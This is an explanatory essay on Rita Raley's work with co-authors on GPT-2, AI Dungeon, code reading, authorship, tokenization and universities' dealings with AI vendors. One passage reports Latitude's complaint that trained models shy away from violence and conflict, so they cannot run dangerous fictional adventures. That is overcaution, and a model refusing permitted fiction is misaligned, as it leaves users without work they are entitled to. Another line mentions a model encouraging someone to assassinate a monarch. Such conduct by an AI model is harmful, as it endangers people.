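# Rita Raley on language models, authorship and the study of AI in the humanities

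## Playing with GPT-2 and reading its code, 2019–2023

Rita Raley is a professor of English at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who writes about language models, programs that learn from large collections of text and then generate text. She began with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI announced in 2019, and has since written about authorship, the AI industry's dealings with universities and how the humanities should study AI. Most of this work has two authors. Raley wrote the two articles on GPT-2 with Minh Hua, whose field is computer science. Her co-authors on later pieces include Jennifer Rhee, Fabian Offert, Russell Samolsky and Matthew Kirschenbaum.

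A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In GPT-2 these pieces are tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. The program stores each token as a number, such as 1716 for "become" and 1718 for "took". When a user types a prompt for the model to continue, the program looks up the numbers for its tokens and puts them through a long series of calculations. These use the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training has repeatedly adjusted to bring the predictions closer to real text. The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in the smallest GPT-2). The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculations. For this reason, Hua and Raley (2023), in *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, prefer to call this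 process "sampling" rather than "writing".

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they total 1. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. When T is near zero, the program picks the most likely token every time and the text becomes repetitive, so developers usually leave some randomness in.

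Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, for example to make it better at legal prose or recipes. It changes the model's weights but not the code that runs them, and much of the argument over Hua and Raley's later claims depends on that difference.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of English text from some eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In February 2019 it released only a small version, with 117 million parameters, and held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, according to *2019*, a history in 50 Years of Text Games of the adventure game that made GPT-2 popular. Raley later wrote about such warnings as a form of publicity. OpenAI also published samples from the full model, the best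 known of them a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In August it released a version with 774 million parameters, and two graduate students reproduced the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November.

### AI Dungeon 2 and "citizen NLP"

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, had built a text adventure on the small version of GPT-2 at a hackathon that spring. The options it offered were barely coherent. Walton rebuilt the game on the full model, fine-tuned it on stories from the website ChooseYourStory and put it online on December 5, 2019, as AI Dungeon 2. Unlike older text adventures, which accept a fixed set of commands, it let players type any sentence, and the model would continue the story.

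Every new session of the game copied about five gigabytes of data from one server to another, at a cost of 30 or 40 cents. The bill reached $50,000 in three days, and the university laboratory paying it had to stop. Within twelve hours players had worked out how to share the file among themselves. The game had 100,000 players after a week and more than a million by mid-February 2020.

Hua and Raley published an article on it that year in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*. They gave the game the opening OpenAI had used for its unicorn story, and in the game's version the explorer began massacring the herd. Three commands let them change the story. "Revert" took it back to an earlier point. "Remember" stored a piece of information that the program then supplied to the model at every step, and Hua and Raley used it to finally get the game to treat the player as a unicorn. "Alter" let them rewrite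 the model's own sentences. In one story they had not specified an inventor's sex, and the game had made the inventor a man. They changed a single pronoun from male to female, and the model's next line referred to the inventor as "she".

Hua and Raley saw this as a small instance of a person revising a machine's decision. They did not suppose that it removed the model's bias, and it could not have, because the edit changed only the text from which the model was predicting. Such a model tends to write "she" after "her", but its weights were unchanged, so the next player's inventor would most likely have been a man again. Changing that would have required collecting the players' corrections and training the model on them.

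Hua and Raley's own fine-tuning tests did change the model's weights. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters for an hour on gibberish from a website that imitates Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library containing every possible book. They wanted to know whether so little nonsense could undo the model's training on nearly 40 gigabytes of meaningful text. It did, and the model produced nonsense even when they prompted it with ordinary English. When they trained it on visual poems, in which the arrangement of the lines makes a picture, it kept the shapes and filled them with new words. An attempt at a new "Jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, failed because they didn't have enough nonsense verse to train on. Hua and Raley made no great claims for these exercises, which taught them by practice about overfitting, the tendency of a model to match a small training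 set too closely. The gibberish test is still the most instructive thing in the article, because it shows the model's behavior changing entirely while the program stayed the same.

Hua and Raley called what the players were doing "citizen NLP", after natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They hoped that ordinary users would help to test language models and to shape them through use. The usual tests of the time suited GPT-2 poorly. GLUE, a standard benchmark of nine language tasks, scored answers as right or wrong, but GPT-2's main ability was open-ended writing, which has no answer key. Players, meanwhile, were probing the model every day and comparing notes on a Reddit forum with 31,000 members. Hua and Raley likened the game to Borderlands Science, a puzzle whose players help to map the microbes of the human gut. They conceded that players,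 like social media users, got free use in return for their labor and data. They did not propose a formal method of evaluation.

### The game after GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, as Hua and Raley were finishing their article. OpenAI kept the weights and charged customers to use the model through an API, which returned its output without giving them the model itself. That summer Latitude, the company Walton had founded with a brother, began offering GPT-3 to paying subscribers. Players could still revert and alter the text, but they could no longer keep the game available by sharing copies of the model, as they had in its first week.

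In April 2021, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had found players typing words that led the game to generate stories of sexual encounters involving children, and it told Latitude to act at once. Latitude switched on a filter without telling players first. Some complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Others objected to the company's plan to have staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, which could include lawful fiction about adults. Around the same time, a player discovered a security flaw that left every story in the game open to the public. The player downloaded several hundred thousand stories and found sexually explicit vocabulary in 31 percent of a sample of 188,000.

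The company later gave a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, in which Latitude learned of the stories first and approached OpenAI. Latitude then had to choose between OpenAI's filters, which were too strict for a game with fantasy violence, and building its own on a very short deadline. It built its own and did the job badly. An automated system banned some players by mistake. Community members found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning, so the company removed it and trained a new model, but then learned that OpenAI's underlying model contained such material too. Some players had lost their accounts over passages the model had written. Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021 and later changed its main supplier.

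In May 2021, a contractor posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories to the message board 4chan. OpenAI had passed the stories to a data-labeling vendor without Latitude's knowledge or permission, according to Latitude's account of the leak in AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*. Some authors on ChooseYourStory had also been upset to find their stories, which Walton had used for fine-tuning, in a public code repository, according to 50 Years of Text Games.

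Hua and Raley were right about the testing. Players found the bad training data, the security flaw and the filter's mistakes, in some cases before the company did. But they could not shape the model themselves, because they had no access to the weights and no say in the contract between Latitude and OpenAI. They could only complain, cancel and leave. Some of what they wrote did become material for improving OpenAI's systems, but in a way that they had not agreed to and Latitude did not know about. The word "citizen" therefore overstates their position. Latitude has a stake in how OpenAI's role is described, but it admits enough of its own failings for its account to be credible on the main points.

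### Core and ancillary code

In 2020 Hua and Raley doubted that reading a language model's code would reveal much. A special issue on critical code studies, a field in which scholars interpret software much as critics interpret other texts, gave them a reason to try. This led to their 2023 article, whose main contribution is a distinction.

GPT-2's public repository holds five Python source files. One of them, model.py, defines the network and computes the predictions, and Hua and Raley call it core code. They call code ancillary if ordinary developers can replace it. The ancillary files are two short programs that print GPT-2's output, one with a prompt from the user and one without. The other two files are harder to classify. One converts text to numbers and back, and the other samples the tokens. Core code is hard to read even for a programmer, since it consists of operations on huge arrays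 of numbers and is easier to follow as mathematics. Ancillary code uses plain commands such as "input", "encode" and "print".

The distinction shows where someone without a laboratory can intervene. Walton's game replaced OpenAI's two printing programs with a file named play.py. It surrounded the model with code that trimmed unfinished sentences, changed the narration to the second person, and joined the player's moves and the model's replies into a story. The "Revert" feature works by lowering a counter in the stored story, although it looks sophisticated.

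Hua and Raley also interpret a setting in one of OpenAI's printing programs, nsamples, which controls how many texts the program produces. The program's loop runs as long as nsamples equals 0 or the count is below nsamples, so if the value is 0, only a keystroke, a full memory or a power failure will end it. Hua and Raley take the zero as a sign of where human control ends, since a person starts the machine and has no further part, and they hold that people and machine learning systems should not interact in this way. This interpretation relies heavily on a programmer's convention. Zero is the default for nsamples, and in the same file it also means "no restriction" for a setting that limits how many candidate tokens the program considers. The example does show, more modestly, that when to stop is set outside the model, in a line of code that a beginner could change.

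Their other main case is *This Word Does Not Exist*, a website that displays invented words with definitions. Thomas Dimson, a former engineering director at Instagram, fine-tuned GPT-2 on dictionary entries in which special markers separated the word, its part of speech, its definition and an example of its use. The model learned to produce strings with the same markers. Supporting code then splits each string at the markers, and the site lays out the pieces as an entry. One entry defines "cochiadiography" as a noun meaning "art and literature relating to these matters".

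The program also compares its output with a blocklist of 5,763,399 entries, which Hua and Raley describe as a screen for hate speech. The list opens with "killing and scalping" but soon includes "more complex" and "and guards", and they ask what taboo such phrases could touch on. The invented word "bastardistic" got through, which they offer as proof that the list is arbitrary.

Hua and Raley have very probably mistaken what the list is for. Dimson's program has to avoid presenting real words as invented ones. *This A.I. makes up gibberish words and definitions that sound astonishingly real*, in Digital Trends, describes a final step that checks for this, though in its account the program checks the training data. A list of ordinary phrases would suit that check, and "bastardistic" would pass because it is not a word. Hua and Raley reproduce a line of code in which a score named "creative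 words" falls as more of the output matches the list, which makes sense if a match means that the word already exists. Many entries also contain "@-@", which stands for a hyphen in a collection of Wikipedia text that researchers often use, as in the title "Arihant @-@ class" in Hugging Face's *wikitext 2 raw v1 forbidden titles*, so the list probably came from an encyclopedia. AI Dungeon did have a profanity filter, which replaced any of 114 words with asterisks, and the comparison may have misled them. The mistake is awkward for a method that rests on close reading, because the contents of the list suggested a purpose that the surrounding code contradicts.

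### How far interfaces configure behavior

In their conclusion, Hua and Raley credit GPT-2, by which they mean the model and everything around it, to a wide range of developers, from amateurs to professionals. They grant that a few companies hold most of the data, but they see the research as more distributed than it looks. They want scholars to work on other open models and to join the debate over what outsiders may do with GPT-3's API.

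This rests on their claim that GPT-2's behavior, as users experience it, is "configured by its myriad interfaces rather than its internal predictive logic engine". GPT-2 only continues text, and it needs additional code to act as a dungeon master or a lexicographer. The claim is largely true of GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, but less true of their own two examples, because Walton and Dimson both fine-tuned the model before building interfaces around it. Dimson's code can split a string into four parts only because he had trained the model to insert the markers.

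The claim is weaker still for chat models. OpenAI released ChatGPT just as Hua and Raley were completing the article, and they added a note saying that its structure of input and output is no different from GPT-2's. The note is correct about that structure, since the model still takes in text and predicts the text that comes out, and the program supplies the earlier conversation again at each turn. But the makers of chat models also train them on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of replies, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Much of what users notice, such as the helpful tone and the refusals, comes from weights that this training has changed.

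AI Dungeon's later history is a practical test because its makers specialized in ancillary code. In early 2025, Latitude complained in *Wayfarer 12B* that such training had steered the vast majority of models away from darkness, violence and conflict, which left them unable to run a dangerous adventure. The company then trained its own model to let characters fail and die. Latitude reports in *Harbinger-24B* that it trained a later model with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights so that preferred outputs become more probable than rejected ones. These are a company's descriptions of its own products, but a firm with years of experience building interfaces is unlikely to have paid for training if a better interface had been enough.

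Ancillary code, such as stored instructions, filters, memory and access to other software, still greatly affects what a chat model does, and developers without a laboratory can still write it. Latitude also made Wayfarer's weights public, which gives outsiders back some of the freedom they had with GPT-2 in 2019. But the ranking in which the interface configures and the model merely predicts no longer holds.

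### The sentience claim

In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's conversational model was sentient. Hua and Raley mention the episode and propose to "empirically rebut the fantasy of model sentience" by mapping the code. Their evidence is the website *This Word Does Not Exist*. They write that it exposes GPT-2 as "a mere function returning four pieces of structured lexicographic data", even though good output may tempt people to imagine a mind.

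Dimson chose the four pieces of the output, a word, a part of speech, a definition and an example. A person behind the same website could type all four on request, and nobody would conclude from this that the typist felt nothing. The format of an output is not evidence of whether whatever produced it has an inner life.

Core code is more relevant, but it does not include the model's weights. The file model.py specifies which operations the network performs, and what the network computes depends on whether it runs with OpenAI's weights, random weights or weights trained for an hour on gibberish. Hua and Raley acknowledge this limit. They write that the calculations are too massive for any one person to parse, and they imagine a future scholar who has GPT-2's code without its weights and finds the exercise "radically limited". In 2020 they had already argued that understanding how a language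 model functions is different from knowing it, and that the code of AI Dungeon would not be very revealing by itself. If code alone could not explain the game's stories, it is unlikely to settle whether the model has experiences.

Reading the code does remove some poor reasons for believing that a machine has a mind. Someone who has seen a program paste the earlier conversation back into the prompt will not take a chatbot's recall as a sign of inner life. Core code would also be relevant evidence under theories that consciousness requires a particular architecture, such as feedback loops inside the network, because it shows whether the loops are there. Hua and Raley do not invoke such a theory or define sentience. Their analysis supports the narrower point that GPT-2's fluency is no reason to think it sentient, but it does not provide the empirical rebuttal they announced.

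## Generated text, authorship and reading, 2020–2024

After the work on GPT-2's code, Raley turned to the status of the text that models produce. In "Critical AI" (2023), their introduction to a special issue of the journal *American Literature*, Raley and Rhee argued that text from GPT-3 has "no proper subject". Someone can claim the text afterwards, which makes it look like a person's considered expression. But in their view, people, training data, input and output are now so entangled that nobody can determine whose language it is or, "by extension", who is responsible for it.

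When a user types half a sentence and GPT-3 finishes it, the result depends on the user's words, the weights OpenAI set, the writing of millions of strangers and a random draw. None of those strangers can identify their contribution, because ordinary training keeps no record of which text changed which weight.

Raley and Rhee thought the problem was most pressing for hate speech, and gave GPT-4chan as their example. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, created it in 2022 by fine-tuning an open model on several years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board that Raley and Rhee call the most active platform for far-right extremism. He then used bots to post thousands of the model's messages on the same board. Neither the original posters nor anyone else had composed the new abuse line by line.

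But Kilcher was clearly responsible, since he chose the data, trained the model and ran the bots. A newspaper is likewise responsible for printing an anonymous libel, even if the author is never found. Raley and Rhee therefore claim too much with "by extension", since it can be clear who is responsible for publishing a sentence even when it is unclear who owns it. Their argument works better where several parties contribute to one result. For example, when AI Dungeon's automated system banned players over passages the model had written, it put all the blame on the one contributor it could punish.

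Raley and Rhee also describe a conversational program whose sources are easy to trace. The artist Stephanie Dinkins trained *Not the Only One* on oral histories from herself, an aunt and a niece. Much of the entanglement thus comes from how much text companies collect, and a language model can be built with far less.

### Subword tokens

A year later, in *AI and the University as a Service*, Kirschenbaum and Raley looked for the difference between generated text and earlier writing in the tokens. Their essay opened a group of articles in PMLA, the journal of the Modern Language Association. Computers have long translated typed letters into numbers and voltages, they wrote, but typists generally got the words they had typed, whereas people who prompt a model get words it has generated from probabilities. The tokens used to calculate those probabilities are often subwords, fragments that need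 not match anything a linguist would recognize. Their example is "th", which a tokenizer could pick out using Byte Pair Encoding.

Philip Gage published Byte Pair Encoding in 1994 as a way of compressing files. The method starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbors into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. In a corpus that contains "the" five times, "this" three times and "hat" twice, the first merge is "th", because t-h occurs eight times and the next most common pair, h-e, occurs five times.

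| Step | The corpus at this step | Most frequent pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t h e (5), t h i s (3), h a t (2) | t + h, 8 times | th |
| 2 | th e (5), th i s (3), h a t (2) | th + e, 5 times | the |
| 3 | the (5), th i s (3), h a t (2) | th + i and i + s, 3 times each | depends on the rule for ties |

To split new text, the program applies the merges in the order it learned them. After the first two steps, it would divide "that" into "th", "a" and "t". If its alphabet included the other letters, it would also join the "t" and "h" in "pothole", even though the t belongs to "pot" and the h to "hole". The procedure relies only on counts, not on sound or meaning. GPT-2's vocabulary consists of 256 basic units, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker.

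Kirschenbaum and Raley suggest that arithmetic has "perhaps" eclipsed the rules of language, and say more firmly that the human sign systems on which their profession relied can no longer be taken for granted. Tokens are weak evidence for this. The encoding is reversible, so a program can recover the exact text from the numbers. A compressed file also stores English in chunks that match no part of speech or syllable, and this doesn't change the language. Generated text doesn't require subwords either. Programmers have built models that predict one character at a time, and those models produce text without a human author just as GPT-2 does. Prompting differs from typing because a model predicts the text, whatever units it uses.

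Tokenization turns a word such as "the" into a single number, so the model gets no direct information about the word's letters, which makes spelling and rhyme harder to learn. A tokenizer built mainly from English text splits text in many other languages into more pieces, so the same message takes more computation to process.

Two of the replies in PMLA make the change look smaller. Seth Perlow, in *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024), agrees that tokenizers do not seem to cut language "at the joints", and gives "dv" and "ug" as stranger examples than "th". But Perlow argues that because these odd cuts make computation more efficient, they reveal something quantitative about language that intuition had missed. Dugan and Smith, in *Untimely Models*, point out that the supposedly stable features of language have a history too. Spaces between words and sentences were already part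 of the technology of early print, when readers faced a flood of books and engineers designed revolving desks to hold many volumes at once.

A change in language itself would have to show up in how people speak and write. In *Inside and outside the Language Machines*, another of the replies, Vadde discusses Frederic Kaplan's hypothesis that as people accept the statistically plausible expressions autocompletion suggests, the algorithms' biases gradually pass into ordinary usage. Researchers can test this by comparing people's language over time, but not by examining a tokenizer.

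### "Borges and AI"

In Borges's parable "Borges and I", the narrator is losing himself to a famous author who has the same name. He gets news of this other Borges by mail and sees the name on lists of professors. He lives so that the author can write, and when he tries to escape into new subjects, those become the author's too. Even the good pages belong to language or tradition rather than to the author. The parable ends with the line "I am not sure which of us it is that's writing this page".

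Raley and Samolsky (2024), in *Borges and AI*, read this as anticipating what language models do to authors. A model trains on a writer's work, and readers then cannot be sure who or what wrote a given page. Borges's narrator could still recognize himself in other people's books, or in someone strumming a guitar. Raley and Samolsky think AI leaves less of the author, because it takes in everyone's books. They add that even the draft they are typing in online applications has already been appropriated. They give no evidence for this, and whether it is true would depend on each provider's terms.

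Raley and Samolsky then predict that, in their own profession, machines will do comparative projects, formal analyses, stylistic readings and any other criticism that depends on detecting patterns and anomalies in language. In support, they report that various models could immediately interpret the parable, and that ChatGPT, given their title and abstract, came up with some of their themes. The ChatGPT result shows little, since an abstract normally states a paper's themes. The interpretations of the parable are better evidence, and models have improved a great deal since. The prediction looks right about detecting patterns, but a critic also has to decide which patterns are worth writing about, and they do not consider whether models will be good at that.

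A later experiment comes close to the capture they describe. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had models and writers with graduate training imitate 50 award-winning authors in short passages. When the models worked from prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. But when the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages for both their likeness to the author's style and the quality of the writing.

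Raley and Samolsky end by hoping to invent new forms, some of which AI might not absorb so readily, but they do not name any. In a 2019 essay, they had imagined a future AI archaeologist examining photographs on a satellite, and thought it would be unable to make sense of one that showed the back of a Paul Klee painting. Hua and Raley's fine-tuned GPT-2 had failed at nonsense verse because it had too few examples. If a new form succeeded, people would write more examples of it, and models could learn from them. The form would therefore be hardest for AI to absorb while few people used it, which is a problem for authors who want to be read and imitated.

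### Remainders and intentions

In *Language Machines* (2025), Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, attacks "remainder humanism", which he described to Robin Manley as the habit of saying that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly". Critics who argue this way are always defending what is left to humans, and so neglect the technology and language itself. Raley and Samolsky's wish to preserve "at least a vestige of the unassimilable human author" fits the description well. But they are more self-aware than the label suggests, because they present their belief that models produce mere artifice as partly an emotional defense.

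Weatherby draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its value from its relations to all the other words in the language. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into a matrix of numbers, which the model uses to produce fluent language. Weatherby concludes that language is a system first, and that referring to things and expressing intentions are secondary. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, was sympathetic, but observed that Weatherby seems to assume Indo-European languages when writing about language in general, and that the book's examples come only from English and German.

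Weatherby also relies on the claim that neither people nor software can reliably tell a model's text from a person's. He takes this as evidence that models have captured language "along its most essential axis". The claim is too broad. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, asked readers to judge whether a person or a model had written each of 300 nonfiction articles. The majority vote of five people who often wrote with models was wrong on only one article. The group was small and the models are now old, so today's output may well be harder to recognize, but these practiced readers could reliably tell the texts apart. Weatherby's inference is also doubtful, because two texts can look the same but be produced differently. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words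 without Things*, argues that models' calculation of meaning has a fundamentally different place in the world from human language, however similar the two appear.

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels hold nearly the opposite view from Weatherby's. In "Against Theory" (1982) they imagined waves that draw back from a beach and leave a poem by Wordsworth in the sand. As Bewes explains in *What if?*, they allow only two possibilities. Either some agent meant the poem, perhaps the sea or the poet's ghost, or nobody did and the marks merely resemble words. For Knapp and Michaels, a text's meaning is what its author intended, so without an intention there is no text. In 2023 Kirschenbaum built a forum on AI in the journal Critical Inquiry around their essay. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, infers that, on their view, a language model's texts are not really texts and readers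 who find meaning in them are deluded.

The beach is a poor comparison for a language model, because the waves would have produced English by coincidence, whereas a model produces it by learning from sentences that people meant. Knapp and Michaels could reply that learning from meaningful sentences is not the same as meaning something. This would keep their theory consistent but make it less useful, since GPT-4chan's messages could frighten a reader whether or not they count as text, and a recipe from a model can be correct. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) examines, among other things, audio shows that Google's NotebookLM made from an empty file. It concludes that the author's intention may be gone "but everything else remains", including the words, their context and their reception.

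Bewes, who does not discuss AI, also objects that Michaels's idea of intention has become so broad over four decades that it could cover almost anything a critic finds in a work. An idea that broad might also include the intentions of the people who wrote the prompt, trained the model and supplied its data, which would make model output text after all. Goodlad, in *Humanities in the Loop*, defends intention on the more practical ground that people usually write because they want somebody to know what they mean. That is a good reason for readers to care whether anyone meant what a text says, but it does not require them to deny that model output is text. Raley and Rhee treat the output as text and ask who should answer for it, which is more useful than arguing over the word "text".

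### Student writing

Katz applies Knapp and Michaels's rule to the classroom. A student intends first of all to complete the assignment and earn a satisfactory grade, so under the rule that would have to be what the essay means. But teachers read for something else, such as signs that the student is learning to argue in an unfamiliar style.

Raley and Samolsky think the student essay is especially easy to replicate because its structure and style follow a template. They consider a strict ban impractical now that everyday writing software includes language models. They suggest that some teachers could use prompts to teach the history of artistic styles, or have students work out criteria for evaluating a model's output. But they are not ready to hand over textual analysis entirely, because they believe reading and writing help form the person who does them. This argument is stronger than their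 hope for unassimilable forms. If the purpose of an essay is what writing it does for the student, even a better essay by a model can't serve that purpose.

Perlow proposes asking advanced students for better ideas instead of longer essays. Vadde would show students a remark that Leibniz made about a calculating machine in 1685. Leibniz said that excellent people should not lose hours to calculation when a machine could do it, and Vadde would ask students whether "writing" could replace "calculation" in that sentence. Neither Perlow nor Vadde gives results from a class.

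### Judging generated text

In 2020 Hua and Raley found that the two usual ways of judging generated text were insufficient. The first was to compare it with an original, for example by asking people whether they take a program's Shakespearean sonnet for Shakespeare's. GPT-2 had learned from millions of web pages, so its stories had no single original to match. The second was literary judgment, which critics had developed for art made by people. Hua and Raley did not think this was enough by itself, and they did not want humanists to join the research only at the end to judge the results, like the jury for a writing prize.

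Four years later Kirschenbaum and Raley called on their colleagues to bring "the entire tradition of critical judgment" to the evaluation of models. The two positions are compatible, but the later one puts more emphasis on the method that Hua and Raley had found inadequate. Kirschenbaum and Raley were responding to OpenAI's new store for customized versions of GPT, which they took to imply that the industry considered its benchmarks good enough. They asked whether anyone knows what "good" output is, and whether its qualities can be scored or only recognized by readers, but they did not say how to do the judging.

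Elkins (2024), in *A(I) University in Ruins*, comes closest to giving a procedure for close reading of generated text. Elkins and a collaborator gave leading chatbots ethical problems with no easy answer and asked them to weigh the options and explain the best course. The scores helped reveal authoritarian tendencies in some models, but Elkins found the qualitative differences between the answers more revealing. Elkins also warns against generalizing from one or two outputs, so this kind of reading needs many samples. Vadde doubts that everyone who prompts a model knows what good writing looks like, though a founder of Sudowrite, a company that sells AI tools to creative writers, has said that the writer's role becomes "deciding what's good".

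Studies of readers give some support to that doubt. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that nonexpert readers were more likely to think ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets were written by humans than the poets' own poems, and rated the imitations more highly. *GPT Poetry*, a critique of ChatGPT's poems from that study, finds almost nothing original or interesting in them, and some nonsense, such as "I felt the world amass". The experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment also judged harshly what models wrote from prompts, while other readers were divided. But the experts preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to that of trained writers.

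Literary theory can also suggest what to measure. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) starts from critics who valued what a text leaves open, including Roman Ingarden, who wrote of "spots of indeterminacy" that readers have to fill in. It notes that developers usually treat ambiguity as a failure to follow instructions. The paper is an example of what Kirschenbaum and Raley asked for. However, uncertainty cannot be used to score quality, because gibberish is highly uncertain too.

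## The AI industry, talk of risk and the university, 2024–2026

Kirschenbaum and Raley finished *AI and the University as a Service* in the spring of 2024, when universities were still deciding what to do about ChatGPT. Most of the essay is about how the AI industry presents itself and what it sells to universities.

### Demonstrations, brand names and fear

People stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it. Spam filters, autocomplete and recommendation systems all use machine learning, but most users consider them ordinary features. The term "AI" can still excite or alarm people, and Kirschenbaum and Raley observe that anyone can exploit this, "whether for risk assessments or investment opportunities". The release of a new model both amazes and worries people. When a model does something harmful, such as encouraging someone to assassinate a monarch, people fear for the future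 and are angry at the companies and institutions that failed to protect them.

They call the industry's demonstrations "design fictions", a term designers use for mock-ups of products that do not yet exist. A demonstration shows a few chosen results and leaves viewers to imagine the rest, including the profits. One of their examples is OpenAI's video generator Sora, from February 2024. The unicorn story of 2019 worked similarly, because outsiders could read it but not run the full model that wrote it.

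Kirschenbaum and Raley dislike the word "ChatGPT" even more than "AI". "AI" is vague, but it leads people to discuss bias, safety and public resources. "ChatGPT" is one company's chat program, and they think using its name for the whole technology short-circuits thought. It can also lead to bad rules. A university's "ChatGPT policy" covers only one product, and by March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was already outscoring GPT-4 on a range of benchmarks.

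In their account, universities reacted to each wave of publicity with summits, white papers and task forces, and hired consultants who had helped to stir up the publicity. They include themselves in this criticism. Kirschenbaum joined a task force that the Modern Language Association set up with an organization of writing teachers two months after ChatGPT's release. The task force published working papers that do not count as official policy, so the association could respond quickly while putting off responsibility for a decision.

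### Books3 and the language commons

In September 2023 The Atlantic published a searchable index of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that many people believed companies had used to train language models. Authors who found their books in it were furious. Kirschenbaum and Raley accept that the anger may be justified, but they think copyright is too narrow a way to express it, because an author who sues for infringement is claiming a piece of property and so concedes that culture is a market. They see what the companies did as larger than theft from individuals and call it "an enclosure of the language commons".

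The comparison is with the enclosure of common land in England, when landowners fenced off fields and pastures that villagers had shared. Raley and Rhee had already applied it to WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. People had put those pages online for anyone to read, and OpenAI made a private dataset out of them.

The comparison is imperfect, because villagers who lost a pasture could no longer graze animals there, whereas a copied web page stays where it was and everyone can still use the language. The companies restrict access to the cleaned dataset and the trained model, and they charge the public to use the model. That is still a reasonable complaint, but copyright does little about it, since few people who wrote a web page or a forum post could show a loss worth suing over.

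Kirschenbaum and Raley want public data hubs instead, including an equivalent for language models of HathiTrust, a digital library in which universities pool scans of their books. Humanities scholars would select and look after the texts, and anyone could inspect the texts used to train a model. Hugging Face already hosts many open models and datasets, but a private company owns it.

Because of copyright, a public hub would still need authors' permission or a favorable law to include recent books like those in Books3. It would not stop enclosure by itself, since OpenAI and Google could train on the open data for free and charge for the resulting models. Raley and Rhee had also praised Stephanie Dinkins's family oral histories as an example of data sovereignty, in which communities control the use of data about themselves. A hub cannot be open to everyone and also let each community refuse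 particular uses, and neither essay says which should take priority.

Since then, copyright has proved more powerful than they suggested. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a suit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement partly supports their complaint, because the money was for copyright holders and the public got no dataset. But no AI company has had to pay nearly as much because of an appeal to the commons.

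Open datasets have grown too. In June 2025 Harvard released nearly a million public-domain books for training models. The collection is close to what Kirschenbaum and Raley asked for, although Microsoft and OpenAI helped to fund it. The same month, a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

A commons built from such collections would still favor some languages over others. In *Critical AI Studies and the Foreign Language Disciplines*, one of the replies in PMLA, Ledesma points out that most models are trained mainly on English because most text on the internet is in English. Spain's government was planning models trained on Spanish, which Ledesma expects to add some variety but also to help companies exploit Latin American markets. Kirschenbaum and Raley acknowledge the dominance of English in a note and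 call for multilingual collections.

### University as a Service

Kirschenbaum and Raley use "University as a Service" for a university that works in a similar way to "Software as a Service", where a customer rents a program over the internet instead of owning a copy. The campus provides the lecturers, course content and degrees, while outside vendors provide the technical infrastructure, delivery of teaching and support services. Google Workspace, Zoom and the course management system Canvas already filled much of the vendors' role before ChatGPT, and all three have since added AI features.

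They explain the business with an imaginary sales pitch:

1. A college has to make its lectures accessible to disabled students but lacks the equipment and staff, so a vendor offers to operate the cameras remotely.
2. In exchange, the vendor stores the lectures and trains its own language models on them.
3. In the next funding cycle, the vendor licenses those models to the college, which can add transcription to its subscription.

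The college pays for a product made from its own teachers' work. Subscriptions suit administrators who plan one budget at a time, but they shift decisions to IT departments and leave academic officers to introduce products they didn't choose. Kirschenbaum and Raley also see a political danger. Models are trained on text from platforms such as 4chan, Reddit and X, and vendors could give each campus a version with its own mascot, connected to services from publicity to health. On a campus already under ideological control, adapting the model to the university's "mission" could extend that control.

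Their evidence is uneven. They describe a promotional video for Blackbox.AI, a program that summarizes YouTube videos and writes code. In it, a professor is sad because nobody needs to take classes any more, then opens a Blackbox.AI account. The account that posted the video had about six thousand followers, and they themselves call its message hype. The video shows how one company advertised, but not what universities were buying.

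Kirschenbaum and Raley's other examples are actual services. The University of Michigan announced its own branded tools, based on GPT and other models, in August 2023. Arizona State University announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024 that included personalized applications for writing instruction. They also list ZotGPT at the University of California, Irvine, TritonGPT at UC San Diego, and ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities.

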